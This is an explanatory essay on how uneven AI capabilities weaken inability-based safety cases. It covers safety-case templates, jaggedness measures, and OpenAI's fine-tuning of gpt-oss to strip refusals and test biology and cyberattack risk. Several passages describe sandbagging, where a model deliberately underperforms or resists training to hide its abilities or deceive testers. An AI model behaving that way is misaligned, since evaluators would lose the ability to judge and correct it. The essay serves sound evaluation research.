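# How uneven AI capabilities weaken safety cases built on inability

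## Inability safety cases and uneven capabilities explained

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have written them for decades, and researchers are now working out how to write them for advanced AI models. The simplest kind, an inability argument, is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone removed its safeguards and asked it to. The evidence is mainly tests that the model failed. Nobody can test every dangerous task, and some are too dangerous to test at all, so the argument depends on inferring from the tested tasks that the model would also fail at untested ones.

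How far an inability safety case can generalize from a handful of failures depends on how closely the model's skills rise and fall together. Current models' skills are often uneven. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. That same month, researchers reported that models from several companies miscounted coffee mugs in a picture.

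### Where the practice comes from

The safety case concept began in Britain's nuclear industry, according to Risktec's *Regulatory reform*, which traces it to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. The chemical accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976 then pushed other hazardous industries in Britain and Europe toward safety cases. These industries already had safety standards, but as Kelly (2011) notes in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, the standards were often prescriptive codes, i.e. rules about how to build and run a plant. An operator could follow every rule without asking whether the plant as a whole was safe.

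Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. They count aviation among the industries where safety cases are common, but their use there is less consistent than in nuclear power. Zotov (2021) found in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* that aviation regulators had not yet widely required them, though some operators used them anyway. Zotov also tells air accident investigators that any accident demonstrates that the safety case failed somewhere.

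The use of safety cases has spread, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work. They also acknowledge that critics think safety cases can give false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and review. Most practitioners, however, consider them effective.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch for an imaginary AI model, the objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope covers a model that anyone with a free account can use, and includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in many steps). Once real improvements use up the buffer, the developer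 has to write a new case.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard form of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a test result or another established fact, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Large claims are broken down into smaller ones until each has evidence to support it.

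Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot break into a well-defended computer network, because it failed all forty practice break-ins and the practice networks were easier to enter than a real one. A reviewer could accept the forty failures and still object that the testers may have given the model too little time, or that the exercises may have depended on some fiddly skill that a real attacker could do without. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, meaning a stated reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence. The developer can then answer it with more evidence, narrow the claim, or admit that the doubt remains. Similarly, but on a larger scale, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators read a "risk case" alongside every safety case, so that somebody has the job of arguing that the system is dangerous.

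Safety cases suit AI models less well than they suit reactors. Lee and colleagues point out that a classical safety case depends on predictability, because engineers design the system to a specification and know how its parts behave. Developers train a large AI model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, without specifying what it will be able to do, and they discover its capabilities afterwards.

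### The inability argument and its three relatives

Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for the safety of AI systems into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with nothing restraining it.
- **Control:** the system could not cause a catastrophe given the measures around it, such as monitoring or restricted internet access.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could do serious harm, but it consistently behaves as its developers intend.
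- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge that the system is safe.

They expect developers to rely on these roughly in the order given as systems become more powerful. Inability comes first because, if it holds, nobody needs to know the model's goals or whether the monitoring works. In 2024, it was also the argument implicit in the safety frameworks of several leading AI companies. These frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability above which the company promises stronger protections. A company that found its model below every threshold could argue that the model was too weak to cause catastrophic harm.

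In outline the inference runs as follows.

1. If the model could do the dangerous thing, it could also do a certain safer task, the proxy task.
2. The model failed the proxy task.
3. The testers tried hard enough that the failure shows the model cannot do it.
4. So the model cannot do the dangerous thing.

Anyone who accepts the first three lines of the argument has to accept the fourth. Clymer and colleagues explain what each line requires, and Goemans and colleagues have since built a detailed template of this kind for cyberattacks. A red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe and designs proxy tasks to match. The testers then fine-tune the model on those tasks, for example on human demonstrations, so that it doesn't fail merely because it misunderstood what was wanted. The red team also has to be about as good as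 real attackers at thinking of strategies. Clymer and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify.

The pattern of a model's abilities matters most for line 1. People often make this kind of inference about one another. An applicant who can't wire a plug won't be hired to wire a house, and nobody demands that they fail at wiring a house first. This is reasonable because human skills come in a fairly dependable order, with easier ones first. For an AI model, that order needs separate evidence. If a model can do the hard task in a way that doesn't require the easy one, line 1 is false, and failing the easy task doesn't show that the model can't do the hard one.

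### How "jagged" became a technical term

A capability profile lists how well a model performs across a set of tasks or skills. A profile is uneven when the model is very strong at some tasks and very weak at others, usually judged against what people can do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that machines could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic, and that high-level reasoning took little computation compared with perception. This became known as Moravec's paradox. In 2020 the developers of GPT-3, an early large language model, found it strong on complex language tasks but unreliable at simple arithmetic.

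The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on knowledge workers who used AI. They found that how hard a task looked to people didn't predict whether AI could do it. Two tasks that look equally hard can lie on opposite sides of the frontier, which separates the tasks AI can do from those it can't.

A group at Google DeepMind turned the metaphor into a number. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start from the human average on each task. For task *i*, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human mean *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely people's scores vary. The result is the number of human standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the average person. They then clip it at some limit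 *C*, such as 3, so that one vastly superhuman score cannot swamp everything else:

$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across all *N* tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar z'\right)^2}$$

A model that is equally far above (or below) people on every task gets an index of 0, however strong or weak it is. Humans are also uneven across tasks, but this doesn't affect the index because each task has its own human baseline.

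Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Task | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | Clipped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | -1.02 |
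| Gemini 3 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two scores. That is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 3.01) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 1.82). The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is also smoother because it gained more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

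As Morris and colleagues say, two tasks can only illustrate the method, and the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 is not evidence that models in general are becoming more even in their abilities. The mathematics baseline is a group of experts while the puzzle baseline is not, so the two scores compare models with different kinds of people. Both tests also have a maximum score, which is 2.50 for AIME, with its fifteen questions, and 1.57 for the puzzles. A model that got everything right would have an index of about 0.47, however uneven its abilities were beyond what the tests measure. Some of any decline towards that figure is therefore due to the maximum scores rather than to more even abilities.

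### Unevenness in late 2026

Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they allow that it might be temporary. Evidence from ten months later mostly supports their expectation.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 short questions that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture, following an arrow or reading a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants (different names, or a different layout) that need the same skill. At least three of four human raters had to solve each original using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. Kelly and colleagues put every question to each of 18 models six times.

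The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which required a model to answer every question in a family correctly on four out of four tries, for a total of sixteen correct answers. By that standard the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All five got at least one of the sixteen answers right in every family, though some single questions were beyond them. On average across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The other half came from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others, so an evaluator who saw only one attempt could not tell whether a wrong answer was a lapse or a consistent failure.

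The headline result is also easy to overread because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a panel had answered incorrectly. The exam is therefore a collection of known weak spots, not a sample of everyday requests, though 16 of the 18 models tested were released after the questions were collected, which limits this bias. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the single-try scores of the best models, and nobody measured how often one person would get sixteen in a row right.

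The order of difficulty is better evidence of unevenness than the totals. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models' weakest areas included counting objects and reading text in images, which people find easiest. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was -0.64, so models tended to do better on the types people found harder. The human and model figures come from overlapping but different sets of questions, so only the ordering is comparable. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers.

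Results in mathematics are much stronger. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented results by its models on local smoothing and the Kakeya conjecture, central problems in harmonic analysis, a branch of mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check that found no errors. Yet Claude Fable 5.2, the best of Anthropic's models on Humanity's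 First Exam, completed only 62.4% of the vision families without an error. The version of Claude behind the proof may not be the one that took the exam, so this compares one company's products rather than two scores of a single model, but that difference does not easily explain the gap.

AI results vary widely within mathematics, which a capability profile might list as a single skill. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave a model, with full solutions for 63% of the 372. The other 3,600 or so don't show the model falling short of humans, since people had not solved them either. Results also depend on how people use the model. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt, while the Riemann proof took months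 of repeated work with Claude under an expert's guidance. A score in a capability profile therefore always depends on the effort put into getting it.

### Three meanings of "uneven"

People who call a model jagged may mean any of three things, and they often slide between them.

People who call an AI's capabilities uneven may mean that its profile is unlike a human's, that it contains large differences between tasks (which the jaggedness index measures), or that nobody can predict it, so scores on the tested tasks are a poor guide to scores on the rest. A profile can have the first two properties without the third. A pocket calculator's profile is quite unlike a human's and has enormous differences between tasks, but it is perfectly predictable, so an inability argument for a calculator would be about as strong as such arguments get.

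Uneven capabilities directly weaken an inability argument only when they are unpredictable. A severe weakness in the system doesn't harm the argument, and may even be its basis, if testers know what the weakness is and have good reason to think it will last. Morris and colleagues suggest in passing that a very uneven system might be less able to carry out complex plans alone, which would be reassuring.

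A little arithmetic shows how size and predictability fit together. Let *J* be the spread of a model's scores across all relevant tasks, and let *R²* be the share of the variation that someone could predict from the tests. The typical error in predicting an untested score is then

$$J\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

A smoother model can be a worse candidate for an inability argument than a more uneven one. In an invented example, one model is very uneven, with a spread of 1.5, but the tests predict 95% of the variation, so the typical error is about 0.34 standard deviations. A second model is much smoother, with a spread of 0.9, but the tests predict only 20% of the variation, so the typical error is about 0.80. A reviewer who knew only *J* would wrongly prefer the second model for an inability argument. In practice, the reviewer knows *J* only for the tasks somebody tested, not for all the relevant ones.

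A model's differences from humans weaken an inability safety case indirectly, by misleading the people who design the tests. Red teams choose proxy tasks partly by intuition, based on experience with other people, about which tasks are easier. Where the human order of difficulty is reversed for the model, as it roughly is across the question types in Humanity's First Exam, a proxy that looks like an easy first step towards the dangerous task may not be easier for the model. A red team would avoid this mistake if it measured which tasks are easier for the model.

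How predictable real capability profiles are is an empirical question. The answer depends largely on whether the skills are linked by a general factor, a single quantity behind most of the differences between models. Humanity's First Exam offers a small piece of evidence against predictability. Its question families should make prediction about as easy as any test could, because each has four questions that test one skill in nearly the same wording. If failures came from a missing skill, a model that failed one question should tend to fail the others in its family, but this tendency was weak. Gemini 4 Carbon had no failures in 80.5% of families, against the 77.4% expected if failures on the four questions were independent. Among the twelve best models, most families with any failure had exactly one question that caused it, and the other three were answered correctly on all six tries.

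The failures were more regular across models and across vision as a whole. Different models tended to fail the same question within a family, and in one spatial reasoning family 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Most of the models were also weak at vision in general. So a tester who knew how other models had done, or who asked about vision in general, could have predicted a good deal that the sibling questions did not reveal.

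An inability argument based on that weakness would still hold only as long as the weakness lasted. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 30.5% of the vision families without an error, and its successor, Fable 5.2, completed 62.4%.

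## The view that inability can be shown by testing

In August 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, held that tests were enough to judge the models of the day. AISI said that "arguments based on capabilities evaluations suffice" because those models lacked the abilities required for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control.

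People who hold this view apply it only to fairly weak models. Clymer and colleagues compare such a model to an infant diamond thief, who couldn't steal the diamond however poor the locks were. They rate dangerous capability tests highly for practicality and potential confidence, but poorly for scalability. A model that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities too, so a developer could no longer argue that it was incapable of causing harm.

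The case is convincing for a model far below the danger level. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model. Nobody can say exactly how much GPT-2 would improve with better scaffolding, but it is so far from being able to cause a catastrophe that the amount hardly matters. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* adds that writing out the inability argument behind capability tests makes it easier to see where people disagree and where the argument would fail for a stronger model.

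### Six things a developer has to show

Clymer and colleagues set out a standard structure with six parts:

1. A red team has identified the strategies that users or the model could use to cause a catastrophe if the model had no restrictions.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model unable to do them would also be unable to carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it to do them.
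4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's ability at the proxy tasks.
5. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is about as good as the users and the model at finding dangerous strategies.

Most of the items on the list are there because failure is harder to interpret than success. A model that succeeds once at a proxy task can do it, but a model that fails may only have been asked badly. This is why the list includes fine-tuning on human demonstrations, which teaches the model to imitate the red team. Clymer and colleagues consider this better evidence of inability than reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so has nothing to reinforce if the model never finds a successful approach.

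Imitation can fail too. The model might be able to do the task in a way the demonstrations don't show, the demonstrations might be too few or too similar, or the training process might go wrong. A sufficiently advanced model might resist the training to hide what it can do. Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers don't yet understand well when fine-tuning reliably reveals an ability, so part 4 is partly a research problem.

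Part 6 requires the developer to work out who might attack and how well resourced and determined they would be. The red team will still miss some strategies. The developer can argue that the missed strategies would add too little to make the model dangerous, or that someone will notice new techniques and reassess the model in time.

### From the top claim to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of argument to cyberattacks. It starts with a claim too broad for any test to settle and replaces it with narrower ones through decomposition, which splits a claim into parts, and substitution, which swaps a claim about the world for one about something measurable. For example, a set of exercises can stand in for real break-ins.

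Goemans and colleagues' top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They avoid the numerical limit on risk that Buhl and colleagues used in their imaginary safety case, because nobody can yet evaluate such limits reliably and a number would suggest more rigour than exists. They divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques that defenders already know, and novel ones. A developer can list conventional attacks and test for them, but has to rely on monitoring after release for novel ones, which it can't list because nobody has thought of them.

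Conventional attacks break down further into risk models, scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. They count an AI system as giving uplift when it makes an attacker as effective as someone in a higher tier.

In the branch they develop in full, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst or an engineer who knows little or nothing about cybersecurity. This person tries to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. The developer has to show that the system doesn't raise the attacker to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience or a less skilled hacker for hire. Both have a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks,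 so they differ almost entirely in skill.

Since nobody can safely test this on a real power station, the proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In each exercise, the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Grading is easy because the solver either finds the string or doesn't.

The scores mean little without a human baseline. Ideally, the evaluators would have non-experts and apprentices attempt the exercises with nothing but internet search. If non-experts solved 10% of them and apprentices 35% (invented figures), the broad claim about infrastructure would become a claim that a non-expert using the AI system scores below 35%. Where such experiments are too expensive, experts can estimate the scores. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers in a study may not share the motives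 or constraints of real attackers, and that the shortage of reliable data on human uplift makes inability cases less credible.

Evaluators must also choose a test set-up. They can measure how much better people do with the system's help, or have the system attempt the exercises as an agent, with or without human help. Goemans and colleagues want agent tests as well as human ones because an attacker with some technical skill might build an agent that achieves more than the attacker could by chatting with the model.

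The last step is to rule out a misleadingly low score. One possible cause is "prosaic underelicitation", in which evaluators put in less effort than the attacker foreseeably could. The effort required therefore depends on the attacker. A modest effort may be enough for a case about non-experts, but a case about states needs the best available prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and evaluators must continue until further work brings little improvement. The lower standard for non-experts seems a little generous, since an amateur can download an agent that experts built. Goemans and colleagues partly address this by having evaluators follow public leaderboards for new techniques. They also want independent reviewers to read the documentation and transcripts.

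The other possible cause is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Their main check for sandbagging is fine-tuning, which has the weaknesses that Clymer and colleagues identified.

### Why the easiest attacks come first

Even a coarse list of risk models gets long. With seven tiers of attacker, there are six ways for an attacker to move up one tier. Combining these with just three methods and three kinds of target gives 54 risk models, each of which needs its own exercises, human baselines and elicitation.

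Goemans and colleagues reduce the testing required by having developers test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. They argue that a system that can't enable even these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. AISI makes the same inference more firmly, saying that a system that can't perform the easiest risky actions is "very likely" to be incapable of harder ones.

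The rule applies only to attacks that would do unacceptable harm. A system can help a beginner with a minor intrusion and still pass, as long as it can't help with the simplest attack that would do such harm. The rule also relies on human skills following a fairly dependable order. If a system can't supply the knowledge a beginner lacks, much of which is in textbooks, it seems unlikely to supply the knowledge an expert lacks.

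The rule would fail for a model that found some advanced attack easier than the basic ones, and neither Goemans and colleagues nor AISI supports it with measurements of AI models. They do expect developers to justify their choice of risk models, for example with outside experts' work. Goemans and colleagues also recommend involving national cybersecurity authorities, because governments keep some methods of attack secret and these authorities may know of an easier one than any on the developer's list.

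### Conservative thresholds and monitoring

Two backstops are meant to keep the argument sound when the tests are somewhat wrong.

One safeguard is a conservative threshold. In the invented example above, where apprentices scored 35%, a cautious developer might set the limit at 20%. If a non-expert using the system scored 18%, the system would pass, and real users would have to gain another 17 percentage points from it to match an apprentice. Goemans and colleagues rely on this margin to cover attackers who keep their improvements secret and states that have private collections of vulnerabilities to train on. Clymer and colleagues would measure the margin by testing the model on easier versions or components of the dangerous task to see how close it gets to the full task.

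The size of the margin needed depends on how well the proxy tasks predict the dangerous one, and neither paper proposes a figure. AISI accepts, though, that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. Near the threshold, small errors in the tests or in the threshold itself start to matter, and the developer needs to add other arguments, such as ones about safeguards against misuse.

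The other safeguard is monitoring after release. The developer watches how people use the system and how attackers behave in general, revises the safety case if something new turns up, and keeps an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters: harm may come faster than anyone can respond, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product that is making money.

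The second backstop largely disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because people can copy them and no one can recall the copies. The developer can still learn that its safety case was wrong but can do little in response, so safety depends almost entirely on testing before release.

### The claims left without evidence

Goemans and colleagues mark three claims in their template as assumptions that they don't support with evidence:

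- Conventional and novel attacks together include every attack that matters.
- Choosing suitable tasks and suitable score thresholds is all that it takes for the proxy tasks to be adequate.
- Prosaic underelicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons why a test would understate the system's ability.

The claim that every attack is either conventional or novel is true by definition, because "novel" here means "not conventional". But it establishes little, because every unfamiliar attack goes into the category that depends on monitoring.

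The claim about proxy tasks is more doubtful, because both the tasks and the thresholds measure whether an attacker becomes more skilled. A system could allow a hundred times as many attacks without increasing an attacker's skill. Goemans and colleagues recognize this and recommend that later work consider the scale and frequency of attacks.

The definitions used in the claim about elicitation leave a gap. Prosaic underelicitation covers only techniques that the evaluators could reasonably have foreseen, and sandbagging covers only deliberate failure by the model. A technique invented a year after the test is in neither category, so only the safety margin or the monitoring would catch it.

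Goemans and colleagues also treat every claim as true or false, and suggest that later versions attach probabilities. Adding probabilities could change the verdict considerably. If a safety case depended on ten independent claims and a reviewer was 95% confident in each, the reviewer should be only about 60% confident that all ten were true, since $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$. If one claim were false, the system might still be harmless, but the safety case would no longer show that.

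### A worked case: OpenAI's gpt-oss

The most thorough application of this approach to a real model came in August 2025, when OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss. Anyone could download the model, remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests and train it further. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made these changes to the larger of its two versions before the release to estimate how dangerous it could become, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

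OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods. They trained one version of the model to stop refusing requests, and then trained versions to be as capable as possible in two areas: biology, with access to a web browser, and cybersecurity.

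Wallace and colleagues tested whether these versions reached "High", the capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They compared gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged below High. For biology, they also compared it with three other open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

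| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
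| Four external biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag exercises | Lower | No comparison |
| Five simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | No comparison |

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

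The public version of gpt-oss scored zero on the questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the fine-tuning, the model passed the baseline for human experts. A developer that tested only the public version would have wrongly concluded that the model was unable to answer the questions.

In cybersecurity, the training hardly helped. The score on professional exercises rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues also tried imitation of successful solutions and several ways of choosing among repeated attempts, and none added more than four percentage points. They then estimated how often an attacker would have to retry, with the formula

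$$\text{success after } k \text{ attempts} = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *α* allows for attempts that repeat one another's mistakes. The fitted curve reaches 75% of the professional exercises after 367 attempts. So many attempts would probably deter an attacker who needs to stay hidden on a live network, but not necessarily one who searches published code for flaws in private. The same model could therefore fail as a tool for one kind of attack and be usable for another.

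This should reassure a reviewer more than a check of the public model would, because the tests were much more demanding. The comparison also probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, since Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to fine-tune the other open-weight models as well.

The conclusion about High is less secure, especially in biology, because it relies on OpenAI's earlier judgment of o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be well below the threshold in cybersecurity, but Wallace and colleagues don't say how far below it o3 was in biology. That margin may have been small, since OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High. Wallace and colleagues also relied mostly on reinforcement learning, and Clymer and colleagues consider failure after such training weaker evidence of inability than failure after training on demonstrations.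 This concern applies most to the simulated networks, where every model scored zero without hints, and less to tasks that gpt-oss could already sometimes do, since it had successes to reinforce.

Many of the cybersecurity failures came from the model managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking. Better scaffolding might fix some of this. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolding was basic and their training data limited, and that restoring biology documents filtered out of the original training might add further ability. They also warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level even if each added little to the one before.

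### What the European code requires

European regulators have adopted much of this reasoning. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts drafted the code, which companies can voluntarily use to comply with the EU's AI Act. The rules behind it took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, also hosts the code's rules for the most advanced models on its page *Safety & Security Chapter*.

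Companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimize the risk that a model deceives its testers. At a minimum, they must match what the relevant attackers could get out of the model, and test it with tools and scaffolding like those it will have in normal use. Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time for most evaluations. The code also requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of what the model can do. This goes beyond a fixed list of proxy tasks, which can only reveal abilities that somebody thought to test.

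The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these rules with what eight developers have reported about their tests. The reported practices include flexible limits on how long a model can work in cybersecurity tests, and scores based on five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Signatories to the code must define measurable levels of risk in terms of capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They must also keep a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for under-elicitation, improvements after the test and how accurate similar assessments have been. The code sets no minimum margin, but signatories must explain theirs to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no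 longer hold.

The code also allows an argument by comparison, somewhat like OpenAI's use of o3. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if the new model scores no higher than an accepted model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities and there is no other reason to expect more risk. The company can then skip the independent external evaluation for that risk. This saves a lot of work, but two models with the same benchmark scores may differ on tasks the benchmarks leave out.

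### The assumptions the view depends on

The view depends on whether the proxy tasks are representative, whether the testers brought out the model's full ability, and whether the order in which tasks are hard for the model roughly matches what the testers expect.

The gpt-oss results show how much depends on the choice of proxy. The fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline on long answers about biological threats but scored below it at finding errors in protocols, even after extra training on that skill. Either test alone would have misrepresented the model's ability in biology. The weakness with protocols is reassuring only if an attacker needs that skill and can't get it elsewhere.

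A developer can't measure the effect of elicitation in one field and assume that it is similar in another. The same company, using similar methods on the same model, got large gains in biology and almost none in cybersecurity. A safety margin large enough for cybersecurity could therefore be too small for biology.

Ranking tasks in the wrong order of difficulty would undermine both the easiest-first rule and the choice of proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues propose supporting both largely with human baselines and expert judgment. A conservative threshold doesn't solve this problem, because the margin it adds along a scale of difficulty helps only if the model's abilities follow that scale.

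## The view that testing cannot set an upper limit

Success on a test is easier to interpret than failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues from this difference that evaluations in general can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but not the upper limit that an inability argument needs. If this is right, the cyberattack template fails at its central step, however carefully a developer fills it in.

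### A floor without a ceiling

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, first argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have elicited everything a model can do. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory flaw) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With new scaffolding from a Google project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several, so treating 5% as its limit would have understated its ability by a factor of at least 14.

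They also point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task looks safe, but a few worked examples might be enough for it to succeed at all of them.

For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluators don't need to find the model's true limit, only to get more out of it than any attacker could. Evaluators might manage this with privileges that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning or access to a version of the model without safety training. They lose that advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, and that the evaluations of 2024 were extremely likely to miss something important.

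They allow no such exception for a model that acts on its own, because no human attacker sets the standard and the model might use abilities its testers never found. Fine-tuning helps only with skills that humans can demonstrate. Testers can train a model to exploit known types of software flaw, but they have no examples of a type that nobody has discovered.

Developers also use today's tests to decide whether it is safe to train a larger model. They look for precursors, milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a dangerous ability may follow its precursor before the next test is run, or that one underlying improvement may produce both at once.

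### Assumptions as grounds for stopping

A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), lists what a developer has to assume when it treats a model's failure on tests as evidence of safety. For an existing model, it has to assume three things: the testers have thought of every way the model could cause harm, success at the proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous task, and elicitation was adequate. Forecasts about future models require seven assumptions, including that the gap between precursor abilities and dangerous ones is large enough.

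Uneven capabilities weaken the assumption about proxies most. Even a realistic, well-designed proxy that is closely related to the danger can't support an inability argument if the model has another way to reach the same result. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could perhaps justify the assumption for human attackers, whose methods experts understand. They see no clear way to justify it for an autonomous model, which might work in ways that don't require the tested skill.

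They want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions, justify them and submit them to outside experts. They think development should stop if the justification is inadequate. Goemans and colleagues also write out their assumptions but leave three of them without evidence. They acknowledge that their template doesn't guarantee safety, but expect even an imperfect safety case to make decisions more rigorous. The two groups would list much the same doubts, but they disagree about what a developer may do while those doubts remain.

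### The complaint from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a different criticism from within the field that invented safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name but dropped much of the practice. On their reading, the AI literature presents a system as safe because its developer can't find problems with it at deployment. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, not because the test planes didn't crash. Bird-strike tests are one step among many in that process.

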